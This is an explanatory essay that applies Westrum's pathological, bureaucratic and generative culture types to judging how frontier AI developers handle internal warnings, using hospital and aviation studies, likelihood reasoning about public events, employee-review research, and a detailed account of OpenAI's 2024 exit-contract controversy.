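# Judging the information cultures of frontier AI developers from public evidence, using Westrum's typology

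## Westrum's three types and the signs that distinguish them

An organisation's information culture is its habitual way of handling information, especially information its leaders would rather not hear. The sociologist Ron Westrum, who spent decades studying aviation, health care and the nuclear industry, sorts these cultures into three types: pathological, bureaucratic and generative. He first published the typology in 1988, and in 2004 he presented it to people who work on hospital safety. Software engineers have since adopted it. The typology is also relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they employ people to find out what is wrong with the models, and some of those people have complained publicly about how their employers responded to their findings. Someone inside a company can apply Westrum's types fairly easily, but applying them from outside, with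 only public evidence, is much harder.

Westrum uses "information flow" to mean the movement of information from those who hold it to those who need it. In *Getting information flow*, Westrum (2016) told a Canadian transport-safety meeting that good flow is timely, meets a need of the receiver and comes in a form the receiver can easily digest. He treats information flow as the best single index of a culture because it reflects what leaders care about. Leaders show this through what they reward and punish, and staff learn from it what to pass on. When leaders care mainly about personal power, people see information as a weapon or a danger and hold it back. When departments and their rules come first, information travels through official channels at their pace and tends to stop at the edge of the department. When the mission comes first, people ask who needs to know and tell them.

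*Generative organizational culture*, from Google's DORA research programme on how software teams perform, reproduces Westrum's table comparing the three types. The version below paraphrases it.

| Feature | Pathological (power-oriented) | Bureaucratic (rule-oriented) | Generative (performance-oriented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| Messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
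| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared, along with the risks |
| Links between units ("bridging") | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
| Failure | Leads to scapegoating | Leads to justice | Leads to inquiry |
| Novelty | Crushed | Seen as a source of problems | Implemented |

A messenger is anyone who brings unwelcome information to people with the power to act on it. Westrum says that messengers in a pathological organisation are "shot", though DORA softens the word. "Trained", the odd entry in that row, means that the organisation wants bad news and teaches people to bring it. *Information Flow Cultures* (Westrum, 2021) illustrates this with a story about Wernher von Braun, who led the American Redstone rocket programme. A prototype had gone off course and crashed, and no analysis could find the cause. Then an engineer volunteered that he had touched a circuit with a screwdriver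 and seen a spark. This proved to be the cause, and von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne.

Neglecting information can be as deadly as punishing the people who report it. By Westrum's account, American fighter jets and helicopters had a near-miss over Iraq in 1992. The story came out one night in a bar that the Army and the Air Force shared, but nobody there reported it because it was nobody's job. Two years later, the same kind of encounter in northern Iraq brought down two Black Hawk helicopters and killed 26 people. Nobody had punished a messenger, but responsibilities were narrow and the two services had few working links, which matches the middle column of the table.

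In the row on failure, "justice" is meant as a criticism. A bureaucratic organisation asks who broke which rule and what the proper penalty is, while a generative one asks what in the system let the failure happen. DORA recommends "blameless postmortems", reviews of a failure that leave aside whose fault it was. A generative organisation can still discipline people. The psychologist James Reason, who used Westrum's three types in his work on industrial accidents, thought a culture without any blame "neither feasible nor desirable". *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) argues that a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve severe sanctions, and that staff would find a blanket amnesty unjust. Staff need to know which acts will be punished. So dismissing someone does not by itself make a company's culture pathological.

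Reason thinks that punishing people for what they report does far more damage than the number punished would suggest. He quotes two specialists in aviation reporting schemes who warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop useful reports from coming in. British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they had reported, and between 1990 and 1995 the rate of reports more than trebled. Over the last two of those years, the number of reports in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds. Other things at the airline may have changed too, so these results can't all be credited to the promise. Even so, they suggest that a rise in reported problems need not mean a rise in danger.

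Westrum describes the link between culture and performance as statistical, supported by many case studies but few systematic tests. He accepts that some organisations do well without being generative, for example because of a brilliant algorithm or a charismatic leader. He also points out that good information flow helps an organisation reach whatever goals it has, and safety may not be the main one. An AI company could in principle be generative about shipping products and much less so about warnings that would delay a release.

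### Six responses to a warning

Westrum also lists six ways organisations respond when someone reports a sign of trouble. Excella, a technology consultancy, defines each in one line, and an invented case shows how they differ.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a fault in a safety test two weeks before the release of a new model. The test checks whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. A small program marks the answers, and it counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. The engineer reads a few dozen answers and sees that the model often apologises and then explains anyway. She writes to her manager. The company might respond in any of these ways:

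- Suppression, which means harming or stopping the messenger. The manager tells her to drop the matter, removes her access to the test results and calls her "difficult" in her next review.
- Encapsulation, which means isolating the messenger so that nobody hears the message. The manager thanks her and asks for a written note, which he files. He leaves her off the list for the meeting at which executives decide on the release.
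- Public relations, which means putting the message in a "context" that makes it look small. The executives do hear about the fault, together with a reminder that all tests are noisy, that this is one test of forty and that the new model beat the old one on most of them. The test stays as it was. The audience for this kind of thing can be entirely internal.
- A local fix, which deals with the case at hand and looks no further. The team corrects the marking program for this test, runs it again and reports the true score. Nine other tests use the same program, and nobody checks them.
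- A global fix, which deals with the fault wherever it exists. The team reruns all ten tests, on the new model and on the older models that the public is already using.
- Inquiry, which goes after root causes. The company asks why nobody had read the answers before, who approved the marking program and whether the release schedule left anyone time to check it. Then it changes how it builds and reviews its tests.

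Westrum associates suppression with pathological cultures, global fixes and inquiry with generative ones, and the three responses in between with bureaucratic ones. Excella turns this into a scale, on which each response is a little less pathological than the one before. The scale seems too neat. Encapsulation leaves the faulty test unfixed, just as suppression does, and an engineer dropped from the invitation list may have trouble telling whether she is being neglected or punished. A local fix is the right response if no other test uses the marking program, but someone has to check the other tests to know that. A company can also combine responses. It might rerun all ten tests and still push the engineer out six months later, and the typology has no rule for judging the two together.

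Failing to look further can do great harm. Westrum gives the example of an ATR-72 airliner that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 because of an instability that had already caused an ATR-42, a sister model, to crash. According to Westrum, the manufacturer knew about the instability and decided to keep it out of the accident report, so the people flying the other aircraft did not learn of it.

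### How researchers measure a culture

The normal way to find out an organisation's type is to ask the people who work there. In DORA's survey, staff rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): the team actively seeks information, messengers do not suffer for bringing bad news, team members share responsibilities, the team encourages and rewards work across functions, it treats failures mainly as chances to improve the system, and it welcomes new ideas. The average of the six ratings is the culture score. DORA uses a survey because it sees culture as a matter of perception. This makes sense for warnings in particular, since engineers keep quiet because of what they expect to happen if they speak.

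An average can hide the rating that matters most. A team that gives ratings of 6, 3, 6, 5, 5 and 5 scores 5 overall, which looks mildly generative, even though it gave the statement about messengers a 3. DORA reports that the score predicts how well organisations deliver software, but this does not show that it predicts whether a company will act on a warning about a dangerous product.

Another problem is that people answer mostly about their own team, since five of DORA's six statements begin with "On my team". Adrian Peryer, a facilitator who has worked with technology companies and spent many days in conversation with Westrum, told Hastie in *Information Flow* that people nearly always describe their own team as open and trusting and say the trouble is in some other team. This is one practitioner's experience, and he gives no figures. If he is right, though, every team in a company could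 score well while warnings regularly failed to get from one team to another.

These worries are secondary for an outsider, who cannot run the survey at all. Whoever runs it has to reach the staff, persuade a good share of them to answer and convince them that their employer will not see who said what. For *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, Deilkås and Hofoss (2010) could hand out anonymous forms at regular staff meetings in a Norwegian university hospital, and 1,306 of 1,911 clinical staff filled them in. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or their competitors. The companies may well survey their own staff, but outsiders see the results only if the companies publish them.

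### Why a placement needs a unit and a date

Another difficulty is that a large organisation may not have a single culture. The Norwegian survey by Deilkås and Hofoss used a 41-question form covering seven aspects of safety culture, and measured how much of the variation in scores lay between departments, between wards within them and between individuals. On five of the seven aspects, departments and wards together accounted for 14 to 21 per cent of the variation, and differences between individuals accounted for the rest. The paper's title is therefore slightly overstated, since colleagues on the same ward still disagreed a great deal. But the ward a person worked on did make a difference, most of all to opinions of the unit's own management (21 per cent). For opinions of the hospital's top management, the figure was only 7 per cent.

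Deilkås and Hofoss studied only one hospital, so they could not compare hospitals, but they cite earlier work suggesting that scores may vary more between working groups than between hospitals. *Patient safety culture in resource-limited healthcare settings* (Fekadu, Muir and colleagues, 2025) also found differences between units. In 582 completed questionnaires from five public hospitals in eastern Ethiopia, intensive care units scored significantly lower than other clinical units. Neither study used Westrum's types, and hospitals are not AI companies, but the findings are a reason to be careful about treating what happened in one team as typical of a whole company. A company's cybersecurity group, for example, might handle bad news quite differently from the group that decides on releases.

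Cultures also change. Westrum's main example is Boeing, whose culture he describes as generative during the decades when it built the 707, the 747 and the 777. Employees compared the company to a family. After the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, he argues, new leaders who wanted the company to focus on making money replaced that culture with a bureaucratic one, and he traces the faults of the 737 Max to the change. Kim (2021) similarly sees NASA as generative in the Apollo years and bureaucratic in the Space Shuttle years. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, senior managers stopped early efforts to get outside help in inspecting the shuttle for damage, and a flight director wrote to a colleague that the shuttle programme "did not want any data".

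Both writers knew the outcome when they chose the label, and a bad culture is easy to find after a crash. Kim himself warns about judging with hindsight. The dates still matter, because a description of Boeing that was accurate in 1990 could mislead a reader in 2010. Peryer expects young companies in general to change in a similar way. He thinks most start-ups are generative, because everyone is working on the same thing, and that silos appear once the company grows and hires specialists. If he is right, evidence from when an AI company had a few hundred employees may be a poor guide to its culture a few years later. A usable placement specifies a unit and a period, such as one company's safety testing group in a particular year.

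### The developers and their safety staff

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). Some of their safety staff test new models before release to see whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether they deceive users. Others research alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend, or study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Others watch for misuse after release, or write the policies on which test results should delay a release. A bad result from any of them can set the company back weeks and cost it a good deal of money. Executives outside the safety teams usually decide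 whether to release a model, so a warning has to pass from one part of the company to another before it can change anything.

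## What a public event can reveal about a culture

Outsiders cannot survey a developer's staff, so they work from events that become public, such as a researcher's published resignation letter, a contract obtained by a newspaper, or a company's admission that a test went wrong. Almost any such event is consistent with a bad culture, so it is more useful to ask whether the event is more probable under one of Westrum's types than under the others. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the event's probability under one type by its probability under another. If the ratio is 1, even an alarming event gives no reason to prefer either type.

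Suppose there are 300 AI companies, 100 of each type, and that over some period a departing safety researcher publishes a critical statement at 40 of the pathological companies, 50 of the bureaucratic ones and 40 of the generative ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If a reader knows only that a company is one of the 130 where this happened, the chance that it is pathological is 40 in 130, or about 31 per cent. Before the statement she would have said 33 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing about the company's type.

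Now suppose the news is that the company threatens to take away shares that departing employees have already earned unless they promise not to criticise it, as OpenAI once did in its exit agreements. Say that 30 of the pathological companies, 10 of the bureaucratic ones and 2 of the generative ones do this. Of these 42 companies, 30, or about 71 per cent, are pathological.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
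|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any news | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a critical resignation statement (illustrative) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability after learning of the statement alone | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Chance of a contract threatening earned shares (illustrative) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Probability after learning of the contract alone | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Each type's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of the event under that type, divided by the sum of these products for all three types. Only the ratios between the chances affect the result. The contract is 15 times as probable under a pathological culture as under a generative one (0.3 against 0.02), and the result would be the same if all three chances were ten times smaller. A rare event can therefore reveal much more about a culture than a common one.

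The contract's numbers are based on why each type of company might have such a term. Leaders who fear bad news have an obvious motive to write one. A bureaucratic company might have one because a lawyer copied it from a template and nobody thought it was their job to object. It is hard to see why leaders who want to hear about problems would keep the term once they knew of it, though a few might not know.

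Readers who disagree with these guesses can substitute their own. The calculation can't settle which guesses are right, but it can show where people disagree. If terms like this were common in the industry, with chances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, the probability of a pathological culture would be 46 per cent instead of 71. A reader who keeps the original chances but thinks that only one AI company in ten is pathological, and divides the rest equally between the other two types, would put the probability at 36 per cent after learning of the contract. "Bureaucratic" would then be the most likely label, at 54 per cent.

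Readers can sometimes look up how common a practice is. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), most private-sector employers in the United States now use non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal information, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. An AI company's use of such an agreement is therefore poor evidence of anything unusual. The contract in the example is telling because it threatens earned shares.

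### Exit, voice and loyalty

The resignation statement got almost the same probability under all three types. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the standard account of the choices open to an unhappy employee, helps explain why. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Leaders have more reason to listen to a complaint from someone who could leave, but when leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain.

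Accident researchers call the kind of voice that matters most here "safety voice", which *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie) defines as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm. Outsiders presumably don't see most safety voice at an AI company, because an engineer who finds a faulty test writes to her manager, not to a newspaper. A critical resignation statement is an unusual combination of exit and public voice. It takes someone who has a grievance, has given up on changing things from within, and is willing to accept the consequences of saying so publicly.

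A company's culture affects all of these, in opposite directions. Researchers at a pathological company have more to complain about, but they also have more reason to fear a lawsuit, the loss of their shares or a bad reference. Researchers at a generative company should have fewer grievances, since leaders deal with many of them, but those who still disagree can say so in public without much risk. The bureaucratic company gets a slightly higher number in the example because its researchers feel ignored and have little reason to fear speaking out. One could argue for different numbers, but public criticism is not straightforward evidence of repression, because repression also discourages researchers from criticizing the company in public.

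There is good evidence that the amount of public criticism depends on what people are legally free to say. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. According to the Upjohn Institute, the average employer's rating fell by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", and they hid their identities less often. The effects were strongest in industries where such agreements are more common.

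When the laws changed, people probably began to describe problems that already existed, since these workplaces are unlikely to have suddenly become worse. The drop in ratings was concentrated among employers that already had low ratings, so the contracts seem to have been protecting the worst employers most. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also reports a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies, so the change was not confined to one website.

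Newspapers depend on the same supply of information. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, compared companies that came under state laws of this kind with companies that did not. After the laws, the affected companies got more press coverage, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and the coverage was more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility. An AI developer with strict contracts may therefore have a cleaner public record than a rival with looser ones, even if employees at both have the same complaints. But these laws dealt with misconduct, and a researcher who thinks her employer is releasing models too quickly may not be describing anything illegal, so a similar law might not free her to speak.

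### The warnings that nobody hears about

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases are more likely than others to become public. Contracts are one cause, and another is that warnings that go well rarely make news. If an engineer's manager thanks her for reporting a faulty test and the team fixes it, she has no reason to tell a journalist, and the company may never mention it. The public therefore hears mostly about warnings that someone felt had gone badly.

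Outsiders see the concerns that reach the press, but not the total that staff raised. Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 serious concerns in a year, and that managers deal properly with 97 of them and the other three end up in the press. At another company, people are afraid to speak, so they raise only six, and three of those end up in the press. Newspaper readers see three complaints about each company. A fair comparison would need the number of concerns staff raised, what happened to each one, and some idea of how many they kept to themselves, which is difficult to find out even from inside.

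The number of critical resignations has the same problem. Three in a year is most of the departures if four safety researchers left but a small share if 60 did, and the number who stayed also matters. A company can have a long list of incidents just because it is large, or because it is famous, since journalists give more attention to companies whose products their readers use.

Double counting is easier to avoid. Suppose two newspapers report on the contract in the table, both relying on the same former employee. A reader who counts the reports separately will apply the likelihoods twice and raise the probability of a pathological culture from 71 to about 90 per cent, despite having learned nothing new. Even fully independent reports would not justify the higher figure, because they would only make it more certain that the contract exists, and the 71 per cent already assumes that it does.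 To go higher, the reader needs a different fact about the company that does not simply follow from the first. A threatening letter that enforces the contract would not really count as a second fact.

Hindsight distorts the numbers in another way, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster and generally find some. *Causal and corrective organisational culture* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2021) reviewed case studies of institutional failures and found that managers had ignored warnings more often before fatal failures than before other failures. That comparison is useful, but every case in the review was a failure. To judge how much an ignored warning reveals, we would also need to know how often managers ignore warnings in organisations where nothing goes wrong. In a large company, someone is probably always worried about something, and many of those worries turn out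 to be mistaken.

Evaluators can guard against hindsight bias by judging a decision on what people knew when they made it, and by estimating how likely the possible outcomes were before looking at what happened. This is hard to do consistently, because a warning that seemed like one of 50 when it was raised can look like the only one that mattered by the time of an inquiry.

### What silence means

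Neither contented nor frightened staff complain in public. In the illustrative example, the absence of a critical resignation statement is about as uninformative as the statement was. No statement came from 60 pathological companies, 50 bureaucratic ones and 60 generative ones, so a company known only to be among these 170 is 35 per cent likely to be pathological, 29 per cent likely to be bureaucratic and 35 per cent likely to be generative.

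Hospitals offer a way to test this, because they keep records of both complaints and deaths. *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020) examined 2,017 letters of complaint from patients and their families to 59 hospital trusts in the British National Health Service. Two trained coders read every letter and graded each clinical problem as low, medium or high in severity. Non-clinical problems, such as car parking, counted as zero. The study then compared the complaints with each trust's mortality ratio, which is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected given how ill they were.

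The number of complaints per 1,000 admissions had practically no relation to mortality, with a correlation of 0.077 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A computer's rating of how negative the letters sounded did no better than chance either. The average severity of the problems had a modest correlation with mortality, at 0.268. Because the study tried several measures, this result could easily be due to luck, even with a p-value of 0.04. But the relation between severity and mortality had stronger statistical support (a p-value below 0.01) in a further analysis that accounted for staff opinions, staff incident reports and the size of the trust.

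Reader and Gillespie suggest four reasons why a hospital with few complaints may still be unsafe. Patients may have come to see unsafe care as normal, or may believe that complaining changes nothing. The hospital may discourage complaints, or may reclassify minor ones as informal matters, which removes them from the count. All four could reduce the number of warnings recorded inside an AI company. The number of staff incident reports was also unrelated to mortality, perhaps because it depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how much goes wrong. That fits the experience of British Airways, where reports rose once crews felt safe making them.

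The hospital study in effect recommends reading what the critics wrote instead of counting them. A resignation letter that calls a company reckless adds little. But if the letter describes a particular warning, names the manager who received it and explains what happened next, it is a different event with different likelihoods, so the numbers in the table no longer apply.

### Attempts to measure culture from outside

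Patients are also outsiders, and they are valuable witnesses partly because the hospital doesn't pay their salaries. In *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, Gillespie and Reader (2022) used software to measure safety incidents in comments that patients and families in England posted online. The measure was associated with hospital mortality and independent of the incidents that staff reported. Patients often said that nobody had noticed or corrected the incidents they described. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalents are probably users and outside testers, who can report what a model did but usually can't see who inside the company already knew about it.

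Researchers have also tried to judge the cultures of other organisations from public material. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed this work. Unobtrusive indicators measure culture from existing material, such as annual reports, codes of conduct, emails or employee reviews, without questioning staff. Of 3,184 articles on organisational culture, the review found only 35 that used such measures, with 135 indicators between them.

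They judged that 54 of the 135 indicators did not measure culture, often because it was unclear whose values the data reflected. For instance, a count of lawsuits may reflect the values of the people who sue more than those of the company. For the other 81, they looked for evidence that the indicator was sound in itself, such as consistent results, and evidence that it correlated with an independent outcome. Twelve indicators had both kinds of evidence, 52 had one and 17 had neither.

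The outcomes in the 12 successful cases included company earnings and employees' performance ratings. The indicators measured how much a company cared about results, teamwork, its staff or its customers. None of the 12 measured integrity, although researchers had tried to measure it more often than any other subject, and the review did not use Westrum's types to classify the indicators. So the best-tested outside measures of culture do not cover what happens to a person with bad news.

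The review also gives reason for caution about judging AI developers by their published policies. Indicators drawn from large amounts of text by many people, especially employee reviews, generally did better than indicators drawn from company policies and practices. Managers write annual reports for investors and may describe the company they would like to have. Employee reviews avoid that problem but may attract disgruntled staff. Reader and colleagues conclude that such indicators can supplement staff surveys but not replace them. In a separate project, *Safety Culture Indicators*, two groups of six experts rated a long list of indicators and kept 27. The project similarly concluded that even these give only limited insight.

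*Crowdsourcing Job Satisfaction Data* (Landers, Brusso and Auer, 2019) tests how well employee reviews agree with a survey of all staff. The test was possible because the US government surveys its whole workforce every year and publishes the results. The study averaged the answers of more than 400,000 federal employees by agency and compared those averages with the agencies' Glassdoor ratings. It covered 27 agencies, after excluding those with very few ratings.

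| Subject of the rating | Correlation between Glassdoor and the staff survey |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 0.516 |
| Senior leadership | 0.578 |
| Culture and values | 0.576 |
| Work–life balance | 0.350 |
| Pay and benefits | 0.208 |
| Career opportunities | 0.191 |

A correlation of 0.516 means that the Glassdoor ratings account for about 27 per cent of the differences between agencies' survey scores. The result for culture was a little better, but Glassdoor's culture rating also had a correlation of 0.902 with the site's overall rating, which suggests that people who like their job give high marks for culture too. The survey questions that stood in for culture were about feeling empowered, rewards for creativity and the banning of practices such as illegal discrimination. None of them asked what happens to people who report bad news. Landers and colleagues advise against using Glassdoor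 to compare employers directly, especially when their scores are close.

Bigger samples help with some of this. *Are Employer Reviews a Valid Source of Data?* (2025) examined 1,463,503 British responses to the job site Indeed's survey on well-being at work. It found that data on individual employees was biased by who chose to answer and by a tendency to give all-or-nothing ratings, but judged the data on whole employers a valuable supplement to surveys with random samples. Negative reviews are also scarce. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that jobseekers rate reviews with more negative information as more helpful, but that the people who write them are more likely to hide part of their identity. An outsider then has trouble telling whether a complaint comes from a safety researcher or a salesperson.

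Using a computer to read the reviews does not avoid these problems. *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews* (2025) used a language model to sort reviews from Glassdoor and a rival site, Blind, into four types of culture, which are not Westrum's. The model's label matched that of at least one human coder for 65 per cent of reviews. This is a lenient test, because when two coders disagreed, matching either one counted as agreement. *Insider Stories* (2022) reports a higher figure, a correlation of 0.71 between a computer's score for a company's "atmosphere" and the star ratings for culture. But the score and the ratings came from the same website, and reviewers who praise the atmosphere in writing will naturally give a good rating as well, so the correlation provides little independent confirmation.

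The staff survey is itself an imperfect measure. Landers and colleagues point out that some federal employees may have feared the consequences of answering negatively, in which case Glassdoor reviews could be more honest than the survey. *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* notes that some health care studies, but not all, have found a link between safety culture surveys and patient outcomes. Closer agreement between an outside measure and a survey would be welcome, but it would not prove that the measure can identify a company that ignores warnings.

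These methods also need hundreds of reviews or dozens of organisations, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Reviews of a whole company are weak evidence about one group within it, and the group that matters here may have a few dozen members. For such companies, the practical alternative is to examine public events one at a time and look for a pattern across them. Reader, describing a tool that combines many unobtrusive indicators, similarly notes that no single indicator can establish what a company's culture is.

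### Four questions to ask of each event

Without real frequencies, nobody can calculate a trustworthy likelihood ratio for an event at OpenAI or Anthropic, but one can still roughly estimate its size by asking questions.

- Does a document or a named witness establish the fact? A signed contract, a court filing or a company's own admission usually will. An anonymous account may well be true, but the reader has to allow for the chance that it isn't. If there were one chance in three that the contract in the example did not exist, the probability of a pathological culture would drop from 71 per cent to a little under 60.
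- Does the event concern a messenger or a failure? Westrum's types differ in how people handle bad news and mistakes. A bitter argument about strategy or pay may say a lot about a company and still not help to place it. The same goes for a researcher who resigns because she opposes the company's whole plan. Her managers may have listened carefully, understood her and disagreed.
- Who decided? If the chief executive approved a punishment, knowing that it was for a warning, this says something about the company's leadership. If a manager did it alone, it may reveal the habits of one team, at least until someone higher up learns of it and either reverses it or lets it stand. The date matters as well, because the people who made a decision may since have left.
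- What else explains it? A company might dismiss a researcher soon after she raised a concern because she raised it, which would be retaliation, or because she had leaked trade secrets. The timing fits both. Flattering events need the same treatment. A new policy that protects whistleblowers could come from leaders who want to hear bad news, but a new law or a recent scandal could also have produced it, and the text of the policy might be identical in all three cases.

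## Contracts that restrict what departing staff may say

The contract in the earlier example, which threatened shares people had already earned, is modeled on one that OpenAI gave departing staff until spring 2024. The case is unusually well documented, because the news site Vox published the documents and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the provision existed. Nobody seriously disputes what the terms were, but people still disagree about who knew of them and why they were included.

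### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. An employee normally earned a grant of units over four years, and the units already earned were called "vested". Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could not sell units on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranged for investors to buy them. Many employees expected to make more from their units than from their salaries.

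When someone resigned in 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter and a contract called a general release. According to the letter, anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. A release is normally a promise not to sue over things that happened during the job. This one also had the following terms:

- The employee could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a way likely to harm its reputation. The term had no end date, and it made no exception for statements that were true.
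- The employee had to keep the terms secret for ever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
- If OpenAI could show that the employee had broken these promises, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.
- The offer lapsed after seven days, even though the letter spoke of 60.

In return, the employee got to keep the vested units. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for a promise of silence, but OpenAI was offering people something they had already earned.

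The release made exceptions for giving information to any state or federal agency and for talking about sexual harassment. A former researcher could in principle have told a regulator that a model was dangerous, but would have risked losing a large sum of money by telling a newspaper that the company was careless.

A longer document gave the threat its legal force. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, governs a holding company for staff equity. The agreement cancels the units of anyone who leaves and does not sign a release within 60 days. The company may also remove former employees and cancel their units if it decides in good faith that keeping them as members would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A company could try to use that power against a critic. The agreement also lets the company's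 manager decide who may take part in a tender offer.

### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign the release, which put his equity at risk. TIME puts that equity at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo reckoned it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by a duty of confidentiality from when he was hired and could not reveal technical secrets.

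The refusal mattered beyond one person's freedom to speak, because people who had signed could not explain their silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from 2024, argues that the secrecy term also kept many current employees from learning what they would face when they left. It puts the number of former staff under the restriction in the hundreds.

Kelsey Piper first reported the story in Vox on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. A second report five days later drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, including emails to people who had hesitated to sign. One former employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity and that the company was "just doing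 things by the book".

A third former employee declined the first contract and hired a lawyer. Vox reported that OpenAI then sent different papers, with a warning that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. The person would then have kept the units but might never have been able to sell them. OpenAI could therefore say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and its spokesperson said so after Piper's first report. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

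On 18 May Altman posted an apology, writing that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, and that he had not known about it but should have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about the contract at a regular staff meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the nondisparagement term from its standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. If the company keeps to that letter, Kokotajlo has not lost his units after all.

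Westrum's six responses fit these steps roughly as follows.

| Date in 2024 | What OpenAI did | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Refused extra time, then threatened to bar a former employee from tender offers | Suppression |
| 17 May | Told Vox that it had never cancelled vested equity | Public relations |
| 18 May | Apologised and said that it was already changing the exit papers | Public relations, with the promise of a local fix |
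| 22 May | Let staff question the executives | Unclear without knowing what the answers were |
| 23 May | Dropped the term and released former staff | Global fix, with gaps |

The fix had several gaps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the people released as "a majority" of past employees, not all of them. The exception for mutual promises could have covered some senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated their own terms. Few former employees publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, although some may have preferred not to discuss it. The memo also left tender offers unresolved. OpenAI's spokesperson told Vox that former staff had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but that statement did not cover people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. CNBC reported in June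 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part equally.

If OpenAI held an inquiry in Westrum's sense, it did not make the results public. Altman wrote that the provision was "on me", and Kwon told staff he was similarly responsible for how long it had gone unnoticed. Taking the blame is decent, but it does not explain who wrote the terms, who approved them or why nobody changed them when departing staff objected.

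### Whether the correction began before the story

In a message to employees, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. If this is right, someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem and begun to correct it before any journalist called. Few people correct embarrassing mistakes unprompted, so this would count somewhat in OpenAI's favor.

There are reasons to doubt that the repair had got very far. Lightcap signed exit papers with the same kind of terms as late as 29 April. "About a month" is vague, so he could have signed them just before or just after the discovery. But nobody seems to have told former employees in the meantime that they could ignore the threat, and those who had signed under pressure remained bound. They did not learn they were free until 23 May, six days after the first Vox report.

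OpenAI's actions in those six days are weak evidence about its culture. The news had caused what Vox called a "firestorm" among employees, many of whom had units and could easily find work at a competitor, so leaders of any of Westrum's types would have had a strong motive to back down. A generative company might have done so more fully or with a better explanation, but even a pathological one would probably not have kept the contract once everyone could read it. Dated emails showing that OpenAI's lawyers were already preparing in April to release former staff would be better evidence than the release itself, if OpenAI published them.

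### What the executives knew

Altman's statement that he had not known about the clauses is hard to reconcile with the signatures. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the head of human resources, signed the letter with the 60-day rule. Lightcap signed the releases. Altman's signature appears three times on the signature page of the holding company's agreement, which contains the power to cancel units. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into that agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

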